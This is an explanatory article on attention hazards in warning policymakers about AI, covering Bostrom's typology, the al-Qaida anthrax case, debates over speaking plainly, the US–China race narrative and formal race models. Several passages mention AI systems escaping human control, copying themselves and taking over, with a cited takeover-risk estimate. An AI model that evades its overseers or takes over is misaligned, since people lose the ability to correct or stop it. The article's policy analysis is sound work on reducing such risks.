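# Attention hazards in communicating AI's dangers to policymakers and the public

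## What an attention hazard is and how the idea applies to AI

An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. A newspaper that reports at length on an obscure poison may prompt a reader to use it, even if the facts have been in pharmacology textbooks for decades. With artificial intelligence, the worry is mostly about warnings. People who think advanced AI is dangerous want governments and the public to take the danger seriously, but what makes AI dangerous also makes it attractive. An official who hears that AI could overturn the balance of power may decide to build it first, and a criminal who hears that a model can find flaws in banking software may decide to try it.

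Worry about attention hazards made some early writers on AI strategy reluctant to speak openly. It recurs in arguments about rivalry between the United States and China, and it is relevant to the AI company Anthropic's decision in 2026 to tell the public what its model Claude Mythos could do. The term predates these debates about particular models and comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues ways that knowledge can do harm.

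### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer from a research group concerned with existential risk, stresses that a hazard can exist even if no harm follows. Its author adds in the comments that hazardous information may still be worth sharing on balance. A warning about AI may therefore be an attention hazard and still be worth giving.

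Bostrom classifies these hazards in two ways. The first is by mode, meaning how the information travels: as data, as an idea, through attention, through a template that others copy, through what a statement signals about the speaker, or through vivid wording that evokes states of mind dry prose would not. The second is by effect: stronger adversaries, damage to social norms and markets, errors of reasoning, lost enjoyment, failures of computer systems, and the general dangers of technological progress. Every hazard has both a mode and an effect. For example, public talk that leads an enemy to a better weapon is an attention hazard by mode and what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard by effect.

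A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. The bare idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that such a bomb works encourages others to try. An attention hazard can arise even when every fact has long been public. In Bostrom's example, public discussion of how to defend against viral attack may signal to an enemy that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

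With AI, these types of hazard tend to occur together. When a company announces that its model has an unexpected ability, the announcement is an idea hazard because it shares a new fact, and the headlines and hearings that follow add an attention hazard. Bostrom's catalogue also lists an "artificial intelligence hazard", but this refers to the threat from a program's own intelligence, not to how people talk about AI.

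### How a warning shortens a search

Most of the many possible ways to do harm are impractical or would achieve little, so an adversary who wants to do a lot of damage has to search for the ones that would work. This search takes time and money and risks exposure. Defenders do a similar search to learn where they are most vulnerable, and when they discuss their findings in public, they save the adversary some of that work. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their findings may be to an adversary.

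Suppose exactly one of N avenues is potent, and an adversary tries them in random order without repeating any. The potent one is equally likely to come at any position from 1 to N, so the expected number of tries is (N + 1)/2. With 20 avenues, that is (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5. A correct warning that narrows the field to 4 cuts it to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The effect is larger still for an adversary who can make only three tries, because the chance of success rises fivefold, from 15% to 75%.

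| What the adversary has heard | Expected tries | Chance of success within three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning; 20 avenues | 10.5 | 15% |
| A correct warning that names 4 | 2.5 | 75% |
| A mistaken warning that names 4 | 12.5 | 0% |

In the last row, the adversary tries four duds before the other 16 avenues, which gives 4 + (16 + 1)/2 = 12.5.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the model is crude. Real adversaries do not search at random, and one who had already settled on the same four avenues would learn nothing from the warning. The hazard depends on how much attention a statement adds beyond what its audience would have paid anyway, which varies with the audience. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, openness about easily discovered dangers does little harm, because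 such actors probably know of them or will soon find them. When the bad actors are many and unskilled, most of them may never reach even an easy insight on their own.

Unusually direct evidence for this mechanism comes from a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri sent to al-Qaida's military chief in April 1999, which René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make. He may have been referring to William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. Al-Qaida started its programme in May 1999, on a budget of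 $2,000 to $4,000.

The case is weaker than the quotation makes it sound. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaida's interest in such weapons to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri first relied on never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax. American warnings may have drawn the group's attention to a weapon, but they did not supply the means to make it, and they seem to have led the group to greatly underestimate how hard that would be.

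### From warning to race, and from warning to misuse

This mechanism raises two fears about AI. One is that warnings will push states into a race. In one scenario, a researcher tells a government that advanced AI could give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The researcher offers this as a reason for caution, but officials take it as a reason to hurry, so they fund a national programme and relax the rules for domestic firms. A rival government notices, reasons the same way and follows, and each side can then cite the other as proof that the race is real. This can happen even if the idea is new to no one. A ministry may have had the relevant papers on file for years, but a well-placed warning moves AI up the state's list of spending priorities.

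A model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, summarised in *AI race*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, helps explain why a race would be dangerous. Several teams compete to build AI, and each can speed up by skimping on safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if disaster follows, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 to 1. When e is 0, a team loses nothing if a careful rival wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so a team that would otherwise lose should accept any gamble that leaves some chance of a safe win. A race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest between states that one of them must win, plausibly raises e. The wiki entry gives a similar warning that public leaders who describe AI as winner-take-all may hinder cooperation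 and worsen conflict.

Information about a race does not always make the race worse. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later game-theoretic study, finds that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may start cutting corners on safety if they are close.

Bostrom gives the example of a government that builds a database holding vast quantities of information about its citizens. Perhaps that government can be trusted to use it well, but a more pernicious government elsewhere may see in it "an inspiring precedent" and build a comparable system for its own ends. The second government only has to notice that such a database is possible and worth having. Lewis and colleagues report a roughly similar case from history. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this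 as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. They give the episode half a sentence and cite a single history of weapons programmes for it, so it is better evidence that a prohibition can draw attention to the weapons it bans than of how often this happens.

The other fear is that announcing a danger will help criminals and terrorists. A developer might announce that its model can do something harmful, such as find security holes in common software, so that defenders can prepare. An attacker who had been weighing other methods learns that this one works, and either seeks access to the model or waits for a comparable one. Unlike the officials in the race story, the attacker already meant harm. The announcement saves the attacker effort, as in the example of the 20 avenues.

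How much effort an announcement saves depends on what it contains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others so that they can help contain it. It also cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Such methods are close to what Bostrom calls a data hazard. A developer can leave them out of an announcement, but it is harder to avoid drawing attention to the danger, because defenders need to know about it too.

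### Exaggerated and false claims

Bostrom limits his definition of an information hazard to true information because, he says, many of the ways falsehoods do harm are obvious. This limit is awkward for AI, since many of the claims at issue are forecasts. A speech predicting that AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage is an information hazard only if the prediction is true, but the audience may react the same way if it is false.

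The narrative of an AI race can be dangerous even if it is false, because governments act on what they believe. A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs called the "AI arms race" narrative both mistaken and dangerous, arguing that the perception of a race could push every country to deploy unsafe systems, whether or not any of them was in danger of falling behind. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) also assesses the risks of both the narrative and an actual race.

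Some of these cases still fit the definition indirectly. Bostrom imagines a man who believes he must do whatever a certain scripture says, and who does not yet know that it tells him to drink sea water. The command is bad, but the scripture does contain it, and learning that fact harms him. Similarly, a report that a rival's generals expect AI to decide the next war can be accurate even if the generals are wrong.

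Whether a warning is true matters more when the danger is misuse. A mistaken warning can lead an attacker to waste effort on methods that don't work, as the last row of the table shows, and this seems to be part of what happened in al-Qaida's first attempt at anthrax. But this is little reassurance, because a warning that names the right weapon but understates the difficulty may draw people into a field that some of them eventually master.

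The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Anyone who thinks a claim is false can rebut it, though doing so draws some more attention to it. Rebuttal isn't an option when the claim is true, so the speaker can only choose whether, when, how and to whom to make it.

### Bostrom's cautions

These hazards don't justify silence, and much of what Bostrom says about responses is a argument against it. Clumsy suppression often backfires. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it harder. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that late attempts at secrecy are especially likely to backfire, because bad actors learn from a public dispute over whether to release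 something which approaches experts fear most.

Secrecy can also keep out people who would have found a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, so fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the sequence was new and that existing antitoxins didn't work.

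Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance is often more dangerous. When a response is needed, there are options other than censorship, such as putting less effort into discovering or spreading certain information, or choosing a more suitable format for it. Sometimes the problem is that people have only partial information, and the solution is to tell them more. This applies to AI, since an official who has heard only that the technology is powerful may need to hear in more detail why its builders could lose control of it.

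Bostrom is also wary of the people who would run a policy of secrecy, which has often served special interests. He draws on Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness". Kantrowitz held that access to deeper secrets gives insiders status and is the main source of power for many of them. Unsurprisingly, in his view, they see publication as a threat to national security. He also argued that unilateral openness, at least in peacetime, leads to better results even when judged only by military strength. Bostrom reports this argument without endorsing all of it, then says that future science may produce information whose misuse would be catastrophic.

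Each convenient exception to the norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting also weakens them, because they depend on people expecting one another to keep them. Bostrom calls this kind of damage a norm hazard, which is a type of information hazard, and suggests that it may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech and inquiry.

Bostrom leaves the question of policy open. Scholars might stop assuming that all knowledge should be promoted, and bring in outsiders to help decide which fields to encourage, which to leave alone and which to impede. Or they might accept that true information sometimes does harm but hold that people are better off, on balance, with free inquiry. He says it is not trivial to tell which position has more in its favour.

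## Why early AI strategists held back, and the case for speaking plainly

In the 2010s, a small group of people was trying to work out how governments should handle AI far more capable than any that then existed. Some of them doubted that they should raise the subject with governments at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) records an early instance of this doubt. The essay predicts that states will probably end up controlling advanced AI and that hostility between them would make them careless with it. A friend had warned the author against spreading this idea, because governments that took the prospect of a race seriously might start one earlier, leaving less time to make AI safe.

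The essay quotes an anecdote that supports the friend's view. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed runaway AI progress with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, someone asked whether the military might try to prevent it. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power would get there first. This was a single conversation, but it shows how quickly a military audience can go from hearing about a risk to thinking about a race.

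The author still thought the risk of discussing AI's dangers openly was low. Films had already made super-powerful AI familiar, so nobody could contain the basic idea, and governments cannot verify or restrict a technology they know nothing about. If they began thinking decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. The prospect of a race was also a more persuasive argument for global governance than a general wish for harmony. Analysts of ordinary arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public, although the author conceded that those who do worry would keep quiet.

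The point about films is a weak answer to an attention hazard, because a general can see a film about killer machines without deciding to fund AI. The point about negotiating early was better, but it rested on the assumption that there were decades to spare.

Before posting the essay on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, the author asked for advice in two private conversations and came away thinking that posting it would do more good than harm. One reader was still astonished that the author would discuss in public whether public discussion was wise. Another suggested that governments might overlook AI until it was too late, and that people should probably encourage them to overlook it.

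By 2017 newcomers to the field were hearing similar cautions. Miles Brundage (2017), in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, warned that someone could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a state an advantage over its rivals "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation". Because the problem is the omission, the remedy is to discuss cooperation as well rather than to stay silent.

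Carrick Flynn went further in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn recruited researchers and managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He listed attention hazards among the field's unanswered questions and reported wide agreement that, apart from a few safe recommendations, nobody should propose concrete policies yet. He argued that early choices are hard to undo, since a legislature rarely passes the opposite of a law it has just been persuaded to adopt, and "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". In an endnote, he mentioned hearing tentative but at least minimally plausible arguments that drawing wide attention to AI's problems might itself be bad.

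Flynn later marked the essay "no longer endorsed". The label covers the whole essay, including its advice about jobs, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind about attention hazards in particular. Some readers had disagreed at the time. One objection was that if people worried about safety kept quiet, others would shape policy in their place. Because first impressions last, the objection went, it would be better for officials to first hear about AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage.

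### The unilateralist's curse

The Center on Long-Term Risk urged readers to remember the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone. Suppose ten people hold the same harmful information, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

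The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all ten relied on the same argument, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would drop back to 10%. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases.

The usual remedy is to ask other people before publishing, as the 2013 essay's author did. If an author and two advisers would each mistakenly approve a harmful post one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only once in a thousand. But advisers from the same small circle have read the same things and tend to miss the same things, so they offer less protection than this calculation suggests.

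Giving everyone a veto makes the opposite mistake more likely. Suppose that publishing a warning would do good, and that each of the ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If one objection can stop publication, there is a 65% chance that the warning never appears, because the most cautious person decides for everyone. Such mistakes are also hard to correct, since nobody sees the withheld warnings. A majority vote makes both kinds of mistake less likely. If errors are independent, six or more of the ten would be wrong together less than 0.02% of the time, though shared errors would make this far more common.

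The unilateralist's curse is worst for data hazards such as a pathogen's genome, where a single leak is enough to create the danger. Attention usually builds up over many statements, so one rash essay on a niche forum adds little, though a rash briefing to a head of government could add a great deal.

### Would a campaign for a pause backfire?

The old worry returned after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when activists began pressing governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. Some people who wanted a pause feared that campaigning for one would do harm. In their account, early warnings from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, had persuaded many listeners that AI was dangerous and a few that it was powerful, and those few went on to build AI companies. They expected warnings to politicians to have a similar effect. Some governments would decide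 not to build advanced AI, but others would decide to build it first, and governments can do more damage than start-ups. One pause supporter who made this argument put the odds that pause advocacy does more good than harm at about 50:50.

Others replied that it was too late to worry about drawing attention to AI. Several rich companies were already racing, and the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, said that the idea of powerful AI had already gone mainstream. The counterargument was that many things compete for a government's attention, so a government that has heard of AI can still give it more or less.

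A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an international treaty would add three years for safety work, and a race between governments would take away two. A campaign changes the chance of each, so its expected effect is the added chance of a treaty times three years, minus the added chance of a race times two years.

| Assumption | Added chance of a treaty | Added chance of a government race | Expected change in time for safety work |
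| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 4 points | 6 points | 0 |
| The race is nearly certain anyway | 4 points | 1 point | +0.10 years (about 5 weeks) |
| Governments have barely noticed AI | 4 points | 12 points | −0.12 years (about 6 weeks) |
| A treaty is almost out of reach | 1 point | 6 points | −0.09 years (about 5 weeks) |

The numbers are invented, and the starting case is set to break even. The result in this dispute depends mainly on how much a campaign adds to the chance of a race. Both sides expected a treaty to gain a few years at most, so they had less to disagree about there, but one side thought a campaign could hardly make a race more likely and the other thought it could. The total chance of a race matters only because it limits how much a campaign can add. If a race is already 95% likely, a campaign can add at most five percentage points, which on these figures leaves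 it slightly worthwhile. That limit no longer applies once degrees of attention are taken into account, because a state that is already racing can still race harder.

It isn't even certain that drawing attention to AI's dangers would do harm on balance. One reply suggested that governments entering the race might slow it by dividing talent and hardware among more projects. The Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar point in a later revision of its 2013 essay, noting that rival teams that stop sharing insights about safety also stop sharing insights about making AI more capable, so the net effect is unclear.

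The calculation also treats every increase in awareness as having the same effect, which may be wrong. Some strategists think the danger is greatest when governments only partly understand AI. A government that has barely noticed AI does little. One that understands its power but not the difficulty of controlling it is the most likely to race, and one that understands both has reason to slow down. If so, a partly understood warning is worse than either silence or a full explanation, and the case for holding back weakens the more a speaker expects to get across.

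### The case for plain speech

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought that people worried about AI had neglected the obvious option of trying to stop anyone from building a machine they feared would seize control of the world, rather than trying to build a safer one first. Grace found this idea basic enough to deserve at least some consideration.

In a 2023 article for Time, Grace argued that the AI race differs from a classic arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win. The winner of this race may be the AI, so a country that hurries can lose even if it finishes first. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on factors such as how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, and how badly off the slower side would be. An official who has heard only about strategic advantage doesn't know to ask about these factors.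 If the argument is right, the most extreme-sounding part of the warning, that the builders may lose control, is also the part that gives a government a reason not to race.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares makes the broader case for candour. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. It addresses people who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but talk to officials about job losses or bioterrorism because those subjects seem safer. Soares argues that listeners are good at noticing when a speaker isn't being straightforward, and come away thinking the speaker is confused or dishonest. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead officials to the real subject gradually.

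He also thinks the indirection is unnecessary. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, his 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries: superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and the process could start within three years.

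Soares is fairly open about the limits of his evidence. He cannot share all the details of such dinners, and people have told him that the politicians may be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. Most of the elected officials he approached about the book declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so publicly. The authors also approached about seven national security professionals, whose response was much more favorable. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

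The governor's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, was harder to interpret. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because requiring only reports is an odd response to a threat of extinction. He accepts that the episode fits both views. The drafter was later surprised by the praise for the book, but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

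All this is evidence that officials will listen, but it doesn't show what they will do next. An official can find a warning convincing and decide to race because of it. MIRI gives an example in a footnote. Soon after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, US Vice President J.D. Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares thought it was a good one because Vance was engaging with the real problem. On the question of attention hazards, this one answer supports the friends' view, since Vance was still worried about China after reading a detailed warning about loss of control.

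By 2026 some advocates were arguing that the main obstacle to safer AI was a lack of political will, which more research would not fix. They said that companies under competitive pressure leave known safety measures unused, so governments must enforce them, but officials won't act on a danger nobody has explained to them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's conditions and 19% under a strong international agreement. If these estimates are even loosely right, persuading governments could greatly reduce the risk.

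These advocates also accused their own side of censoring itself. Of 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, about 7% raised concerns about loss of control, and fewer than 1% framed them in terms of extinction or humanity losing its power over events. In another consultation, around ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would reject the whole submission. CeSIA, a French think tank, declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks.

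This kind of vagueness causes a practical problem, because officials who adopt a rule without knowing the reason for it cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The fallback that the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested in 2013 would have had the same problem. If talk of a race proved too dangerous, the center suggested promoting international cooperation without explaining why.

One weakness in the advocates' case is that it comes largely from people who run advocacy organisations and judge by their own meetings. Critics also argue that raising alarm without concrete proposals can push people into racing to build AI or founding new AI companies. The advocates reply that concrete proposals now exist, but this only partly answers the criticism, because a government can still become alarmed and ignore the proposals.

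Biosecurity shows how long habits of secrecy can make people in a field rely on judgements they can't examine. People in the effective altruism movement who work on catastrophic pandemics often avoid discussing specific threats. Senior figures disagree about what is too dangerous to share, and they can't easily explain a judgement without revealing the information they want to protect. Junior colleagues therefore learn to defer, and some limit themselves to a short list of approved projects without knowing why those projects were approved.

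Outsiders cannot test the advice either. Buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, at $500 each would cost $40 billion before storage, and the respirators would last about five years. A government asked to spend that much will want to know which pandemics they are for, but advocates feel unable to discuss that. Some professionals outside the movement have grown suspicious as a result. The comparison with AI is imperfect because some of the biological secrets are technical details that could help someone make a weapon. The claim that AI confers strategic power contains no such details, so hiding the reasoning behind it protects less.

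### Other reasons for silence

People may keep quiet about AI risk for reasons unrelated to attention hazards. Besides warning about races, Brundage warned that sensational or low-quality work could discredit the field. Flynn favored delay mainly because nobody yet knew which policies were right. Others fear losing access to officials or sounding extreme.

These motives would lead to different behaviour. Someone worried about attention hazards would be as wary of advertising AI's criminal uses as of telling governments how powerful it could become. Fear of sounding extreme would stop someone from talking about extinction but not about bioweapons, which sound more respectable. In later years many people in AI policy followed the second pattern. They found it easier to raise chemical and biological weapons than AI systems that copy themselves and act without human control, which many of them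 thought sounded "weird". Some experienced colleagues explicitly discouraged others from describing how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) could lead to disaster. This pattern makes little sense as a way of limiting attention hazards, because a warning about bioweapons may tell a terrorist what to try.

It can also leave officials unprepared, because they learn something about what AI can do but not why it is dangerous. An official who hears that an AI system can copy itself may shrug, since people copy files all the time. One who hears that AI can speed up AI research may be delighted.

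Soares's advice addresses the fear of sounding extreme much better than it addresses the worry about races. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader who disagreed with him about many things agreed that people who share their concerns should do so without seeming ashamed, but was not convinced that they should always share them.

Silence can also reflect disagreement. Critics who wanted more people to demand a halt to AI progress once said the silence of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was the loudest of all. But at about the same time, Christiano had published his views on a pause and explained why he wasn't campaigning for one.

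## Whether talk of AI's strategic power has spurred a US–China race

The early strategists feared that telling governments how powerful AI could become would start a race. Ten years later, American politicians and executives routinely say that the United States is in a race with China. Warnings from people worried about safety contributed to this view, mostly after 2020, but so did company lobbying, visible technical progress and some doubtful claims about Chinese plans. There is much less evidence that the warnings have pushed China to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

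### How Washington came to believe in a race

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The White House published reports on AI that October, and in July 2017 China's State Council released a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The order of events suggests that Beijing was reacting to American progress and to Washington's interest in it, though timing alone can't prove this. Go comes from China, so a machine's victory at it was bound to attract attention there even without talk of AI's strategic power.

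The plan caused alarm in the United States, although it looks like ordinary industrial policy, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry and a promise of laws and ethical norms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race narrative, traces American fears of losing to China to the plan's release. If this was an attention hazard, the Chinese government created it by announcing its ambitions.

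American companies soon began citing competition with China to argue against regulation and for more military spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

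Some of the lobbying seems to have rested on a false claim. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but an official who believed the claim would have had as much reason to spend as if it were true.

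People from the AI safety world were more directly involved in the next steps. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked at the commission and then at the White House. WIRED magazine traced the controls to several officials, including him. Carrick Flynn, who had warned in 2017 that an arms race is easier to start than to stop, argued in 2020 for tighter controls on semiconductor exports.

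It is hard to say whether the controls were a safety measure or a move in a race. Someone who fears careless AI development may want to deny a rival chips to gain time, but the rival will see this as an attempt to hold it back.

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea spread among US officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage", in Bostrom's phrase. This is the clearest case of a safety argument becoming a reason to compete, because officials focused on the prospect of lasting dominance and concluded that the United States had to stop China from building AGI first.

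In his essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner counted AI safety among the world's most important problems, but he also wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and which reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. One member of the effective altruism movement had thought it rather self-important to worry about setting off an arms race, since defence leaders would never listen to people like them, but the essay's reception changed that person's mind.

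In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Its 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times and gives no evidence that China was racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, nevertheless told Reuters that China was. It is unclear how much safety advocates influenced the recommendation. A reader who skimmed the witness list found only one organisation with ties to such advocates, and its two testimonies didn't clearly favour or oppose a race.

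Since then, the race narrative has persisted without the premise that AGI is near. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that it showed how close the race was and that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. R1 was real progress that needed no exaggeration. But Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Officials who reject the warnings about AGI are not racing because they believed them. Lobbyists also used the race narrative to oppose safety rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI."

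### What China has done

China's published policy has not centred on AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its main national blueprint, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits only to "explore development paths" for it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) similarly describes Beijing as treating AI as infrastructure and argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying it.

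The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, which is some evidence that China is racing, and a government could hide its intentions. But a national AGI project would need enormous computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool computing resources. Zhipu raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they worry that American racing could change this.

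*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns that talk of AI's strategic power could spur a race. American companies aim their talk of permanent dominance at Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear it too. If they believe it, they have reason to catch up or to hold everyone back, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. However, the reactions Werner documents followed trade restrictions more than speeches. China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. The fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so the chip controls can't fully explain it.

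Talk of a race may do harm even if it doesn't start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues more broadly in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the US–China relationship.

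An experiment on Chinese internet users offers a little support. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded randomly chosen participants of either US–China competition in AI or US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. This suggests that rivalry can make people accept sacrifices they would otherwise resist, though willingness to give up privacy is weak evidence that they would back a crash programme to build AGI.

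### What the race models show

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much risk competing teams would accept. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. For each team, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

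When µ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by d × s. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by d/2. The two effects balance when s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

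Now suppose that both capabilities are public. The stronger team can afford only as much safety as it has lead, because if it took any more care, its rival could profitably cut corners to overtake it. Two random points between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the average safety level is 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The paper's formulas give these results for two levels of enmity:

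| Enmity (two teams, µ = 1) | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but halving enmity helps in every column. It also makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge.

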